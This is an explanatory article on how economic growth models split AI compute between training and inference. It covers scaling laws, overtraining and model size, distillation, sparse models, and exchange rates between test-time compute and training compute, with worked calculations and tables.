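# Dividing Compute Between Training AI Models and Running AI Workers in Growth Models

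## What are the two uses of AI compute, and why do they compete?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text, answer questions or produce computer code run on large numbers of specialised chips. The owner of such chips can use them to build a better AI system or to run an existing one to do work, but an hour of chip time spent on one use is unavailable for the other. Growth models are sets of equations that relate an economy's output to its labour, equipment and technology. A few from the 2020s treat the division of computing power between these two uses as a central variable. They link it to output and investment, and through investment to the hardware the economy will have in later years.

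### Training and inference

Most of the systems in question are language models. A model here is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It operates on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often a single token, while a rare one may be split into several. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) converted web pages containing 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes probabilities for the next one. A program picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

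Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters. The training program feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Inference is the computation that runs the trained model. Both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, each of which counts as one floating-point operation (FLOP). "Compute" means the total number of these operations.

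The boundary between training and running models is less clear in practice. Developers keep adjusting models after release, and some techniques update the weights during use. Developers also use compute for many research runs besides a released model's final training run, and these runs help develop future models without directly producing one. Economists can still draw a usable line based on whether a computation produces new weights.

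### What each use costs

Two approximations cover most of the arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues start from the fact that a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token it processes. Training needs a second step, the backward pass, which works out how the error depends on each parameter and costs about twice as much as the first. With N parameters and D training tokens, this gives:

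- Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token

These are rules of thumb. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates emissions from training, puts the first coefficient typically between 5 and 8 and uses 6 as its baseline. N must count only active parameters, since some models use only a fraction of their weights on each token. Both rules also leave out attention, which relates each token to earlier ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, omits attention because it typically took less than 10% of the compute in models of that time, but its share grows with the length of the text. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, a model that represents each token with 10,000 numbers uses as much compute on attention as on everything else once the text reaches 120,000 tokens.

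Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training then favours the better ones, takes more compute per token than the usual factor of six implies. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each token, another to evaluate it with a reference model, and the usual training compute, for a total of about 10N per token. Part of that total is the same kind of computation as inference.

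The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10^22 in a year, according to *GATE* (2025), a paper by the research institute Epoch AI that presents a growth model with a compute split. If one million of these chips achieve a third of that rate in practice, they provide a yearly stock of 10^28 FLOP. A single large developer can have this much compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

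Suppose the developer already has a model with one trillion active parameters. Each token costs 2 × 10^12 FLOP, so the whole stock serves 5 × 10^15 tokens in a year. That is some 14 trillion tokens a day, or a little over a thousand words for every person alive. Alternatively, the developer can spend the year's compute on one training run, for instance of a successor with ten trillion parameters on 167 trillion tokens:

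6 × 10^13 × 1.67 × 10^14 ≈ 10^28 FLOP

In that case it serves no users for a year. For any split between the extremes, each percentage point of the stock moved into training means 50 trillion fewer tokens for users. The successor will also need ten times as much compute per token to run, because it is ten times as large.

No developer is known to have come close to the second extreme. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a twentieth of the stock in the example. There may have been larger runs, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes data on training compute since 2024 as scarce.

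A developer that runs short of chips can rent more, which eases the competition between the two uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's operating AI compute at only 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. The developer must still choose between the uses, because the money it spends on renting could pay for either one. For the world as a whole, the stock of chips at any moment is fixed. Moving chips from running models to research can also be difficult. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon run some developers' models on their own sites, and Epoch AI points out that the developer may lack the operational control to switch those chips to research.

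### A fixed cost and a recurring cost

Training, unlike inference, leaves behind a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it to other chips without taking anything away from the original. Economists call such goods non-rival, and a recipe is another example. The chip time needed to run the weights is rival, because two users cannot have the same second of it.

Training is therefore a fixed cost, incurred once however many people use the model, while inference is a variable cost that recurs with every token. In the worked example, if the ten-trillion-parameter successor serves 10^14 tokens over its life, its training compute averages 10^14 FLOP per token, five times what inference uses. If it serves 10^16 tokens, training compute per token falls to a twentieth of inference compute.

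Under the two approximations, training a model on one token takes as much compute as processing three tokens when running it, whatever the model's size. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens has therefore used as much compute in running as in training once it has processed 45 trillion. If the one-trillion-parameter model had been trained on that much text, the full stock in the example would process those 45 trillion tokens in just over three days.

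A firm that trains an employee gets one trained employee and has to train the next one as well, whereas an AI developer can train a model once and run many copies of it. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* observes that frontier developers commonly train a model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. Using so many chips for training makes sense because the number of instances has no fixed limit. With twice the chips, a developer can run twice as many copies and also train a better model for all of them to use, so output can more than double. Epoch AI adds that this holds only within limits, because prices may fall as AI output rises and, at some point, further training brings no meaningful gain on a given task.

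Users pay for inference each time they use a model, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* stresses that the dollar cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly.

### Effective compute

Counting physical FLOP misleads over longer periods because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer. *GATE* cites studies finding that the compute needed to train a network to a given level of accuracy halves roughly every 9 to 16 months. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying physical FLOP by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a starting date. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a stock of 10^28 FLOP counts as 2 × 10^28 effective FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* likewise makes capability depend on a product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, so a 10% gain in either has the same effect.

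Better chips and better algorithms enter this measure by different routes. A new generation of chips raises the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and *GATE* puts the starting figure at about 10^18 FLOP per year for each dollar. It does nothing for the chips already in the data centre. A better algorithm, by contrast, can run on all of them at once. In *GATE* the yearly change in effective compute C is:

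change in C = (g × C) − (δ × C) + (I × H × S)

Here g is the growth rate of software efficiency, δ the rate at which chips wear out or become obsolete, I the effective investment in new chips, H the computation that a dollar buys and S the level of software efficiency. Only the last term contains H. *GATE* uses a depreciation rate of 30% a year. If an owner spends just enough to replace the chips that drop out, and the new chips are twice as good as the old ones, the stock after a year is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 times its former size. If instead the algorithms become twice as efficient, the stock doubles even if the new chips are no better.

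Effective compute records the same kind of gain whether an algorithm reduces the compute needed for a familiar task or makes a new task possible. It also omits data, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists as a separate input to capability, and it can't capture steps that chips must perform one after another. *GATE* raises this last problem, citing work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), according to which delays in moving data could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. The year-long run in the example is at the low end of that range.

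### From compute to output

To work out what a given split is worth, modellers need a production function, which gives the economy's output for any combination of inputs. *GATE* uses a standard form in which output depends on physical capital, such as buildings and machines, and on a composite of all the tasks that workers perform. At its default setting, four times as much capital with the same labour yields about 1.6 times the output. Running AI adds to the human labour in the composite on tasks that AI can do. Modellers count this AI labour in digital workers. One digital worker is the amount of running AI that does as much of a task as one person.

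How much this adds depends on how well one task can replace another. A hospital with unlimited help for its paperwork still needs nurses, and past some point more help with paperwork doesn't let it treat more patients. Such tasks are complements. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. When the elasticity is below one, the scarcer input limits output.

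*GATE* combines the tasks into a labour composite, L = (average of xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where xᵢ is the amount of work on task i and the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). The table shows the factor by which L grows in the extreme case where work on some share of the tasks becomes unlimited and work on the rest stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | A third of tasks unlimited | Half of tasks unlimited | Nine-tenths of tasks unlimited |
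|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 (ρ = −5) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.61 (ρ = −0.65, the default) | 1.9 | 2.9 | 35 |
| 0.67 (ρ = −0.5) | 2.25 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | 7.6 | 32 | 100,000 |

At the default, no amount of AI running on a third of the tasks can double the composite. If the people who used to do those tasks move to the remaining ones, the limit rises by half, to about 2.8 times the composite's starting level. Inference brings the economy closer to this limit, while training can raise it by extending the range of tasks that AI can do. Neither is much use alone, since a model that could do half the world's tasks adds nothing to output until somebody runs it.

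The results in the table also depend heavily on a number that nobody has measured for this purpose. *GATE* derives its default value from estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the aggregate economy, and those estimates do not describe how tasks done by AI combine with tasks done by people.

Two more elements of the model involve time. The first is capital accumulation. Next year's capital stock is this year's, minus depreciation, plus new investment. *GATE* assumes that ordinary capital loses 6.5% of its value a year and compute loses 30%, so an economy must keep buying chips to maintain its stock of compute. The second is the discount rate, which is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. At the default of 5%, the benefit from consumption a year from now counts for about 95% of the same benefit today. Inference yields output now and training yields it later, so a higher discount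 rate makes training less attractive.

Epoch AI's documentation for *GATE* describes these elements as a loop. Investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the output pays for further investment. Epoch AI presents the results as forecasts that hold only under the chosen assumptions. The split between training and inference is part of this loop. In a simple illustration, Epoch AI permanently assigns half of all chips to each use. The split isn't constant in an actual economy, so a modeller has to decide what share of compute goes to training and what makes that share rise or fall.

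## How much can longer training cut the cost of running a model?

Developers can also shift compute from inference to training through their choice of model size. They can often reach the same quality with either a large model or a smaller one trained on much more text. The smaller model needs less compute for every token it processes afterwards. Engineers use the term "overtraining" for training a smaller model on more data than would minimise training compute alone. The saving depends on how well extra data can make up for having fewer parameters.

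### The cheapest training run

During training, developers track a model's loss. For each token, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower average means better predictions. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to their final losses:

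L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is a penalty for limited model size, and the third is a penalty for limited data. A, B, a and b are constants estimated from the experiments. Each doubling of D removes the same percentage of the data penalty, so it reduces the loss by less than the previous doubling did.

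If training compute is fixed at 6ND, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where a 1% change in size affects it as much as a 1% change in data, which is where a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that size and data should grow at about the same rate as compute increases, and practitioners simplified this to a rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Kaplan and colleagues' use of the same training schedule for short and long runs.

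To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used as much training compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and outperformed it on a wide range of tasks. It also takes a quarter as much compute to run. This saving required no extra training compute because Gopher was too large for the compute used to train it, even ignoring the compute needed to run it. Training a model smaller than Chinchilla to the same loss would take more training compute.

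### Adding the cost of use

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the problem around. They fixed the loss and looked for the size and amount of data that minimise compute over the model's whole life:

6ND + 2NT

T is the number of tokens the model will process for users, counting both their prompts and its answers. The developer has to forecast T before training starts. The calculation assumes that two models with equal loss attract the same demand.

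At the minimum, the effect of size, a × A/N^a, is 1 + T/(3D) times the effect of data, b × B/D^b, whereas the Chinchilla condition sets the two equal. If a model serves few tokens (T) compared with the number it trained on (D), this factor is close to one and the Chinchilla rule approximately holds. If it serves three times as many tokens as it trained on, the factor is two, and the developer should shrink the model until a 1% change in size affects loss twice as much as a 1% change in data.

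Sardana and colleagues solved the problem numerically with the constants from 2022. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens can save 17% of total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. If the developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data, which saves 28%.

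The case for small models is stronger when measured in money than in compute. A chip can process a prompt or a batch of training text in parallel, but it generates an answer one token at a time and spends much of that time waiting for data from memory. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips achieve 50% of their peak rate in training and 1% when generating text. At a demand of 2 trillion tokens, a Chinchilla-style 70-billion-parameter model then uses 1.3% more compute than the compute-optimal model of equal quality, but costs 36% more than the model that minimises cost. The 1% figure is the low end of measurements from 2022, and a provider that answers many users at once achieves a higher rate, so the extra cost for a large deployment is probably smaller.

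Parameter count is an imperfect guide to running cost. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B processes more tokens per second than the newer Qwen3-0.6B, despite having more than twice the parameters.

The Chinchilla experiments had rarely gone beyond 100 tokens per parameter, so Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, to see whether small models keep learning beyond that point. They trained the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others on at most 1,000. Loss fell throughout, and average accuracy on a large set of tests rose. However, when they fitted the standard formula only to runs with ordinary amounts of data, it overestimated how much extra tokens help in long runs.

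### Halving a 70-billion-parameter model

The constants of 2022 turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read the results of 240 training runs off a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the published paper had rounded an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to bias its predictions. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Chinchilla itself had 20. The new ones agree with the rule of 20:

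L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size penalty is 0.0815, the data penalty is 0.0752, and the loss is 1.974. This loss is equivalent, on average, to guessing among about seven equally likely tokens.

Halving the model raises the size penalty to 0.1037. To keep the loss unchanged, the data penalty has to fall to 0.0530, which takes 3.65 trillion training tokens. Training compute rises by 30%, from 5.88 × 10^23 to 7.66 × 10^23 FLOP. Serving each token takes 7 × 10^10 FLOP instead of 1.4 × 10^11, so the saving offsets the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens have been served.

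The same calculation for other sizes gives the following results, all at equal loss.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (70B = 1) | Tokens served to break even with 70B | Tokens served at which this size is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.0 | – | near zero |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 42 | 1.06 | 0.9 trillion | 2 trillion |
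| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 104 | 1.3 | 2.5 trillion | 9 trillion |
| 25 billion | 7.8 trillion | 312 | 2.0 | 6.5 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,700 | 5.2 | 24 trillion | 360 trillion |

At a demand of 2.5 trillion tokens, the 35-billion-parameter model uses as much lifetime compute as the 70-billion one, but a 50-billion-parameter model would use 7% less than either. At 9 trillion tokens, the 35-billion-parameter model uses the least, a quarter less than the 70-billion one.

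These are small amounts of use for a large developer. The million H100 chips in the earlier example would process 2.5 trillion tokens with the 35-billion-parameter model in under ten minutes. But to reach the same total, a company that serves only its own customers would need to handle almost nine billion requests of the average length Sardana and colleagues assumed.

Shrinking the model further takes rapidly increasing amounts of training compute. Going from 25 billion to 17.5 billion parameters cuts running costs by 30% but multiplies training compute by 2.6. Below about 10.7 billion parameters, no amount of data can bring a model level with the 70-billion-parameter model, because its size penalty alone exceeds the larger model's size and data penalties combined. This is consistent with the falling losses that Sardana and colleagues observed, since a small model can keep improving forever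 without reaching the level of a larger one.

Overtraining can therefore reduce inference compute by at most about 0.8 orders of magnitude (OOM, or factors of ten). *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) uses the original constants and puts the practical limit at a 0.7 OOM reduction in inference compute, which requires 1.2 OOM of extra training compute. With the corrected constants, the same reduction requires about 1.3 OOM.

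All of these numbers depend heavily on the constants. With the original constants, the 35-billion-parameter model would need only 2.6 trillion training tokens and would take 8% less compute to train than the 70-billion one. Sardana and colleagues also published a fit to all their runs, including the longest. It implies about 6 trillion training tokens, twice the training compute of the 70-billion model, and a break-even point near 10 trillion tokens served. That fit comes from models of at most 6 billion parameters, and its exponents are given to only two decimals, so it is a poor guide to the exact figure at this scale, but it suggests that the 30% is more likely too low than too high.

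### Distillation, pruning and sparse models

Developers have other ways to make a model cheaper to run, such as distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of another model, the "teacher". The student gets more information from each position in the text than it would in ordinary training, because it sees the teacher's probability for every token that might have come next instead of only the token that did.

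Distillation requires compute to run the teacher as well as to train the student. If a one-billion-parameter student learns from an eight-billion-parameter teacher, each token takes 6 billion FLOP for the student and 16 billion for the teacher, a total nearly four times that of training the student alone. A developer can store the teacher's output and reuse it for several students. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes a project of this kind with an eight-billion-parameter teacher and about 1.7 trillion tokens. The prepared data took up about 1.5 petabytes, or close to 900 bytes per token, while the text alone needs only a few bytes per token.

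A teacher need not be better than its student. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a student reaches a perplexity of 15.9 on Wikipedia text, while its teacher has 19.5. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain, so lower is better. Developers now also use distillation to combine skills. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' probabilities on text that the single model generated.

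Pruning removes weights from a trained model. Villalobos and Atkinson describe a method that deletes the 20% of weights closest to zero, resets the rest to their starting values, trains again and repeats the cycle. If each round removes a fraction x of the remaining weights, n rounds multiply total training compute by (1 − (1 − x)^n)/x. Cutting a model to a tenth of its size takes about ten rounds and 4.5 times the training compute. At the largest scale in their data, models kept their performance after such a cut. But those results come from image models, and deleting weights saves compute only if chips and software can skip them.

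Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, have had more influence on recent releases. The developer divides most of the weights into groups called experts, and a small routing component picks a few experts for each token. The model in *EMO* (2026) has 128 experts and uses 8 per token, so only 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters are active. Since the factors 6 and 2 apply to active parameters, sparsity lowers the compute per token in both training and inference. The drawback is memory use, because the chips must hold all 14 billion parameters.

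A sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, can be nearly as good as a dense model, which uses all of them. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists two Google models on a leaderboard that rates models by head-to-head comparisons. The dense model has 31 billion parameters and scores 1451. The sparse model uses 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters on each token and scores 1438 with about an eighth of the compute per token. A 13-point gap means the dense model would win about 52% of comparisons, and the error margins overlap. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model with 2.8 billion active parameters outperforms the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on average, though the model's developers ran this evaluation themselves.

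### What developers train now

Villalobos and Atkinson wrote in 2023 that leading models of the previous generation used no overtraining, so the full saving was still available. However, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, and recent models had reached 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

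The next table gives examples from 2025 and 2026. The DeepSeek figures come from the company's report, the Kimi K2 figures from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, and the rest from the *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), an online table that quotes the developers' announcements.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
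|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 109 billion | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 367 | 2,350 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 1,125 | 1,125 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 484 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 188 | 188 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2025 | 30 billion | 3.5 billion | 25 trillion | 833 | 7,140 |
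| GLM-5 | 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 713 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 673 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,460 |

The smallest Qwen3 model is the extreme case. It has 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter. That is six times the highest ratio that Sardana and colleagues tested.

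Only the dense models can be compared directly with the rule of 20. A sparse model has more capacity than its active parameters suggest, so the last column overstates how overtrained it is, while the column before it understates this. The table also omits the best-known closed models, whose developers rarely publish either number.

Even so, Qwen3 32B lies between the last two rows of the worked example, where each further cut in model size multiplies training compute. A developer there has already made most of the savings possible from overtraining. The first halving in size, which takes 30% more training compute, may therefore no longer be available in a growth model that starts from today's systems.

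### Limits on longer training

The supply of text is one limit on longer training. The 17.5-billion-parameter model in the example needs 29 trillion tokens, which is less than Qwen3 used. A 14-billion-parameter model would need about 140 trillion, over three times the largest amount in the table. Developers can generate more text with other models, but this uses inference compute. According to the tracker, more than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens used to train Trinity Large, a 2025 model from Arcee, were synthetic.

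Repeating the same text is another option, but a model that sees a small dataset too often memorises it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines this by giving models only 200 million tokens and as much compute as they can use. Standard training recipes failed, but with a penalty on large weights up to 30 times the usual strength, loss kept falling as the models grew, even at 140 times the Chinchilla ratio of parameters to tokens. If data runs short while compute stays plentiful, developers therefore have a reason to build larger models again, and those cost more to run.

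Overtraining can also make quantisation less effective. Quantisation stores weights with fewer digits so that the model takes less memory and runs faster. Longer training packs more information into each weight, so rounding tends to do more damage, which reduces the expected saving. Developers now prepare for this during training. DeepSeek, for example, exposed V4 to the effects of four-bit rounding in the later stages of training so that the weights could adapt. This again adds to the cost of training in order to make inference cheaper.

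There is evidence that longer training also makes models harder to fine-tune. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, found that drawing many answers from a model favours even smaller, longer-trained models than ordinary use does. This advantage shrank somewhat, but did not disappear, when they fine-tuned the models on specific tasks. However, all of their models had fewer than one billion parameters.

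The break-even calculation also assumes that two models with equal loss are interchangeable. Sardana and colleagues found that loss predicts average test scores well, but less consistently within single categories of tests. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which require neither rare facts nor long chains of reasoning, so two models can have the same loss and still differ on the tasks a user cares about.

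DeepSeek's two V4 models, which trained on nearly the same number of tokens, show that size affects some abilities more than others. The smaller model does worse on tests of factual knowledge. It comes close to the larger one on reasoning if allowed to generate more tokens before answering, but falls behind on the most complex tasks that require many actions in sequence. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) suggests that distillation may be similarly uneven. When a small model needs extra tokens to match a large one, the extra tokens offset part of what it saves on each token.

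## How much training can extra computation at run time replace?

Developers can also train a model less and let it do more work on each question. Engineers call this extra work test-time compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, lists its forms as multiple samples, longer deliberation, search over partial solutions, verification and reranking. A developer sets a model's size once for all users, but can vary test-time compute for each question.

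### Ways to improve an answer

A model uses about the same compute on each token whether the question is easy or hard, so it can do little calculation if it has to answer at once. If it first writes out intermediate steps, each token adds another round of computation, and later tokens can build on earlier ones. A model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10^13 FLOP on a 100-token reply and 10^15 on a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in late 2024, write long chains like this and can correct mistakes along the way.

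Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times. If each attempt has a chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct answer, and 500 attempts have a 99% chance. The user still needs a verifier, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, to pick out the correct answer. The formula applies to one problem at a time, and Roberts and colleagues note that putting a model's average accuracy into it overstates the gain. For a model that gets 10% of a test right, ten attempts raise the score to 65% if it has a 10% chance on every problem, but don't raise it at all if it always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest.

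Without a verifier, a program can sample the model many times and take the most common answer. This works if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If 40% of samples are right but 45% give the same wrong answer, taking more samples makes the program more likely to choose the wrong answer.

Tree search checks solutions before they are complete. A program extends several partial solutions, scores each with a learned verifier, drops the weak ones and continues from the rest. This avoids generating thousands of tokens for a solution that went wrong in its third step, but running the verifier also takes compute. In board games, the branches are moves and replies, and a neural network estimates which ones are worth exploring.

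The method that uses the fewest tokens may not be the fastest. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared longer reasoning chains with voting on mathematics problems. Longer chains needed fewer tokens for the same accuracy, but voting could reach it 1.6 times faster because the samples ran in parallel.

### Measuring the exchange rate

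A growth model in which inference compute can replace training compute must include an exchange rate between the two. To estimate it, researchers test AI models trained with different amounts of compute, vary the inference compute per question, and plot the combinations that perform equally well as a curve. With both amounts on logarithmic scales, the slope of the curve gives the exchange rate, which is how many orders of magnitude of inference compute replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP needs 10^14 FLOP per question to reach a certain score, and one trained with 10^24 FLOP needs 3 × 10^15, the rate is about 1.5. At a lower rate, the same reduction in training compute requires a smaller increase in inference compute.

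The first careful measurement used the board game Hex, in which two players each try to connect their own sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 agents with AlphaZero, a method that combines a neural network with tree search and learns by playing against itself. Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move for agents on the 9 × 9 board. With ten times the training compute, an agent could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute, and this held until the search reached a single position. Each order of magnitude of training compute thus replaced about 1.2 orders of magnitude of test-time compute.

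Jones had expected that replacing training would take much less test-time compute than this. His explanation is that a search only has to improve the move in one position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

Villalobos and Atkinson extended this work in 2023 and compared it with other techniques. They measured the span of each trade, which is how far it can go before saving one OOM of one kind of compute requires more than six OOM of the other. The last column of the table gives the average rate, which is one span divided by the other.

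| Technique | Training span (OOM) | Inference span (OOM) | What developers could still save in 2023 | Inference OOM per training OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | Inference | 0.6 |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | Inference | about 1 |
| Tree search in Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 | Either | 1 |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | 1 | 1.45 | Training | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | Training | 2 |
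| Chain of thought | not measured | not measured | Training | – |

Cheap checking lets a developer trade training compute for run-time compute over a much wider span than the other techniques, but at a worse rate. It also has the weakest evidence, which comes from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that wrote solutions to programming contests. Villalobos and Atkinson had to extrapolate over twice the range of their data. Results for Minerva, a mathematics model, levelled off after a certain number of samples, so Villalobos and Atkinson reported low confidence in the figure for cheap checking.

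In the board game Hex, the combined span of two techniques was nearly the sum of their individual spans. Villalobos and Atkinson regarded this as a special case because many techniques exploit the same weakness. On tasks where answers cannot be checked easily, they expected combinations to save at most two or three orders of magnitude of training compute.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) directly tested how well extra inference compute can replace training in language models. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, they gave extra inference compute to a version of Google's PaLM 2 and compared it with a model about 14 times as large that answered each question once. They used 500 competition mathematics problems, sorted into five levels of difficulty by how often the smaller model solved them in 2,048 attempts, and chose the best way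 to use the compute at each level.

They also made the total compute equal over the life of both models. Both train on the same amount of text, so a model M times as large costs M times as much to train and to run. The smaller model can therefore multiply its inference compute by:

M + 3 × (M − 1)/R

R is the number of tokens the model generates over its life divided by the number it trained on. When M is 14, the smaller model can use 258 times its normal inference compute if R is 0.16, 63 times if R is 0.79, and 16 times if R is 22.

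The smaller model with extra inference generally did better on easy and medium problems, or when R was low. The larger model did better on the hardest problems, where extra inference helped very little, and often when R was high. Snell and colleagues left out the compute needed to judge difficulty, although this took 2,048 attempts per problem, about eight times the largest of the three allowances. They also had to fine-tune the model to revise its work, and the fine-tuned model turned around 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones unless a further step selected the best version.

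### Measurements on reasoning models

These results predate models trained specifically to reason at length. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines more recent systems by averaging the ten best scores at each level of training compute and token use. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

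He puts the exchange rate at roughly 1.4, but the ratio of these token counts is 14, which gives 1.2. If the models with ten times the training compute have about three times the active parameters, each of their tokens takes three times as much compute. The smaller models would then need only about 4.5 times the inference FLOP, for a rate of 0.7. Models at the two levels also differ in age and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training compute. It does suggest that the rate for reasoning models is close to the earlier rates.

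Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, uses a similar rule of thumb, in which each OOM of inference counts as 0.7 OOM of pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform almost like one trained with 10^27. The essay adds that many techniques stop helping well before a 10,000-fold increase. Ruiloba Portilla found that gains leveled off among models from every release period he examined, though newer models could generally use more tokens before this happened.

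### Reinforcement learning compute and inference compute

Reinforcement learning made long chains of reasoning useful, and it also takes training compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord estimated how the gains from this compute compare with those from inference compute. He used two charts that OpenAI had published of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. It rose from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the reinforcement learning compute, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.

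A developer therefore needs about twice as many OOMs of reinforcement learning as of inference compute for the same gain. Ten times as much reinforcement learning gives about the same gain as three times the inference compute, and 10,000 times as much gives about the same gain as 100 times. A later chart covering both o1 and its successor o3 has nearly the same slope, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over four OOMs of reinforcement learning. Ord also found that o3, which had received ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, needed about a third as many tokens for equal performance.

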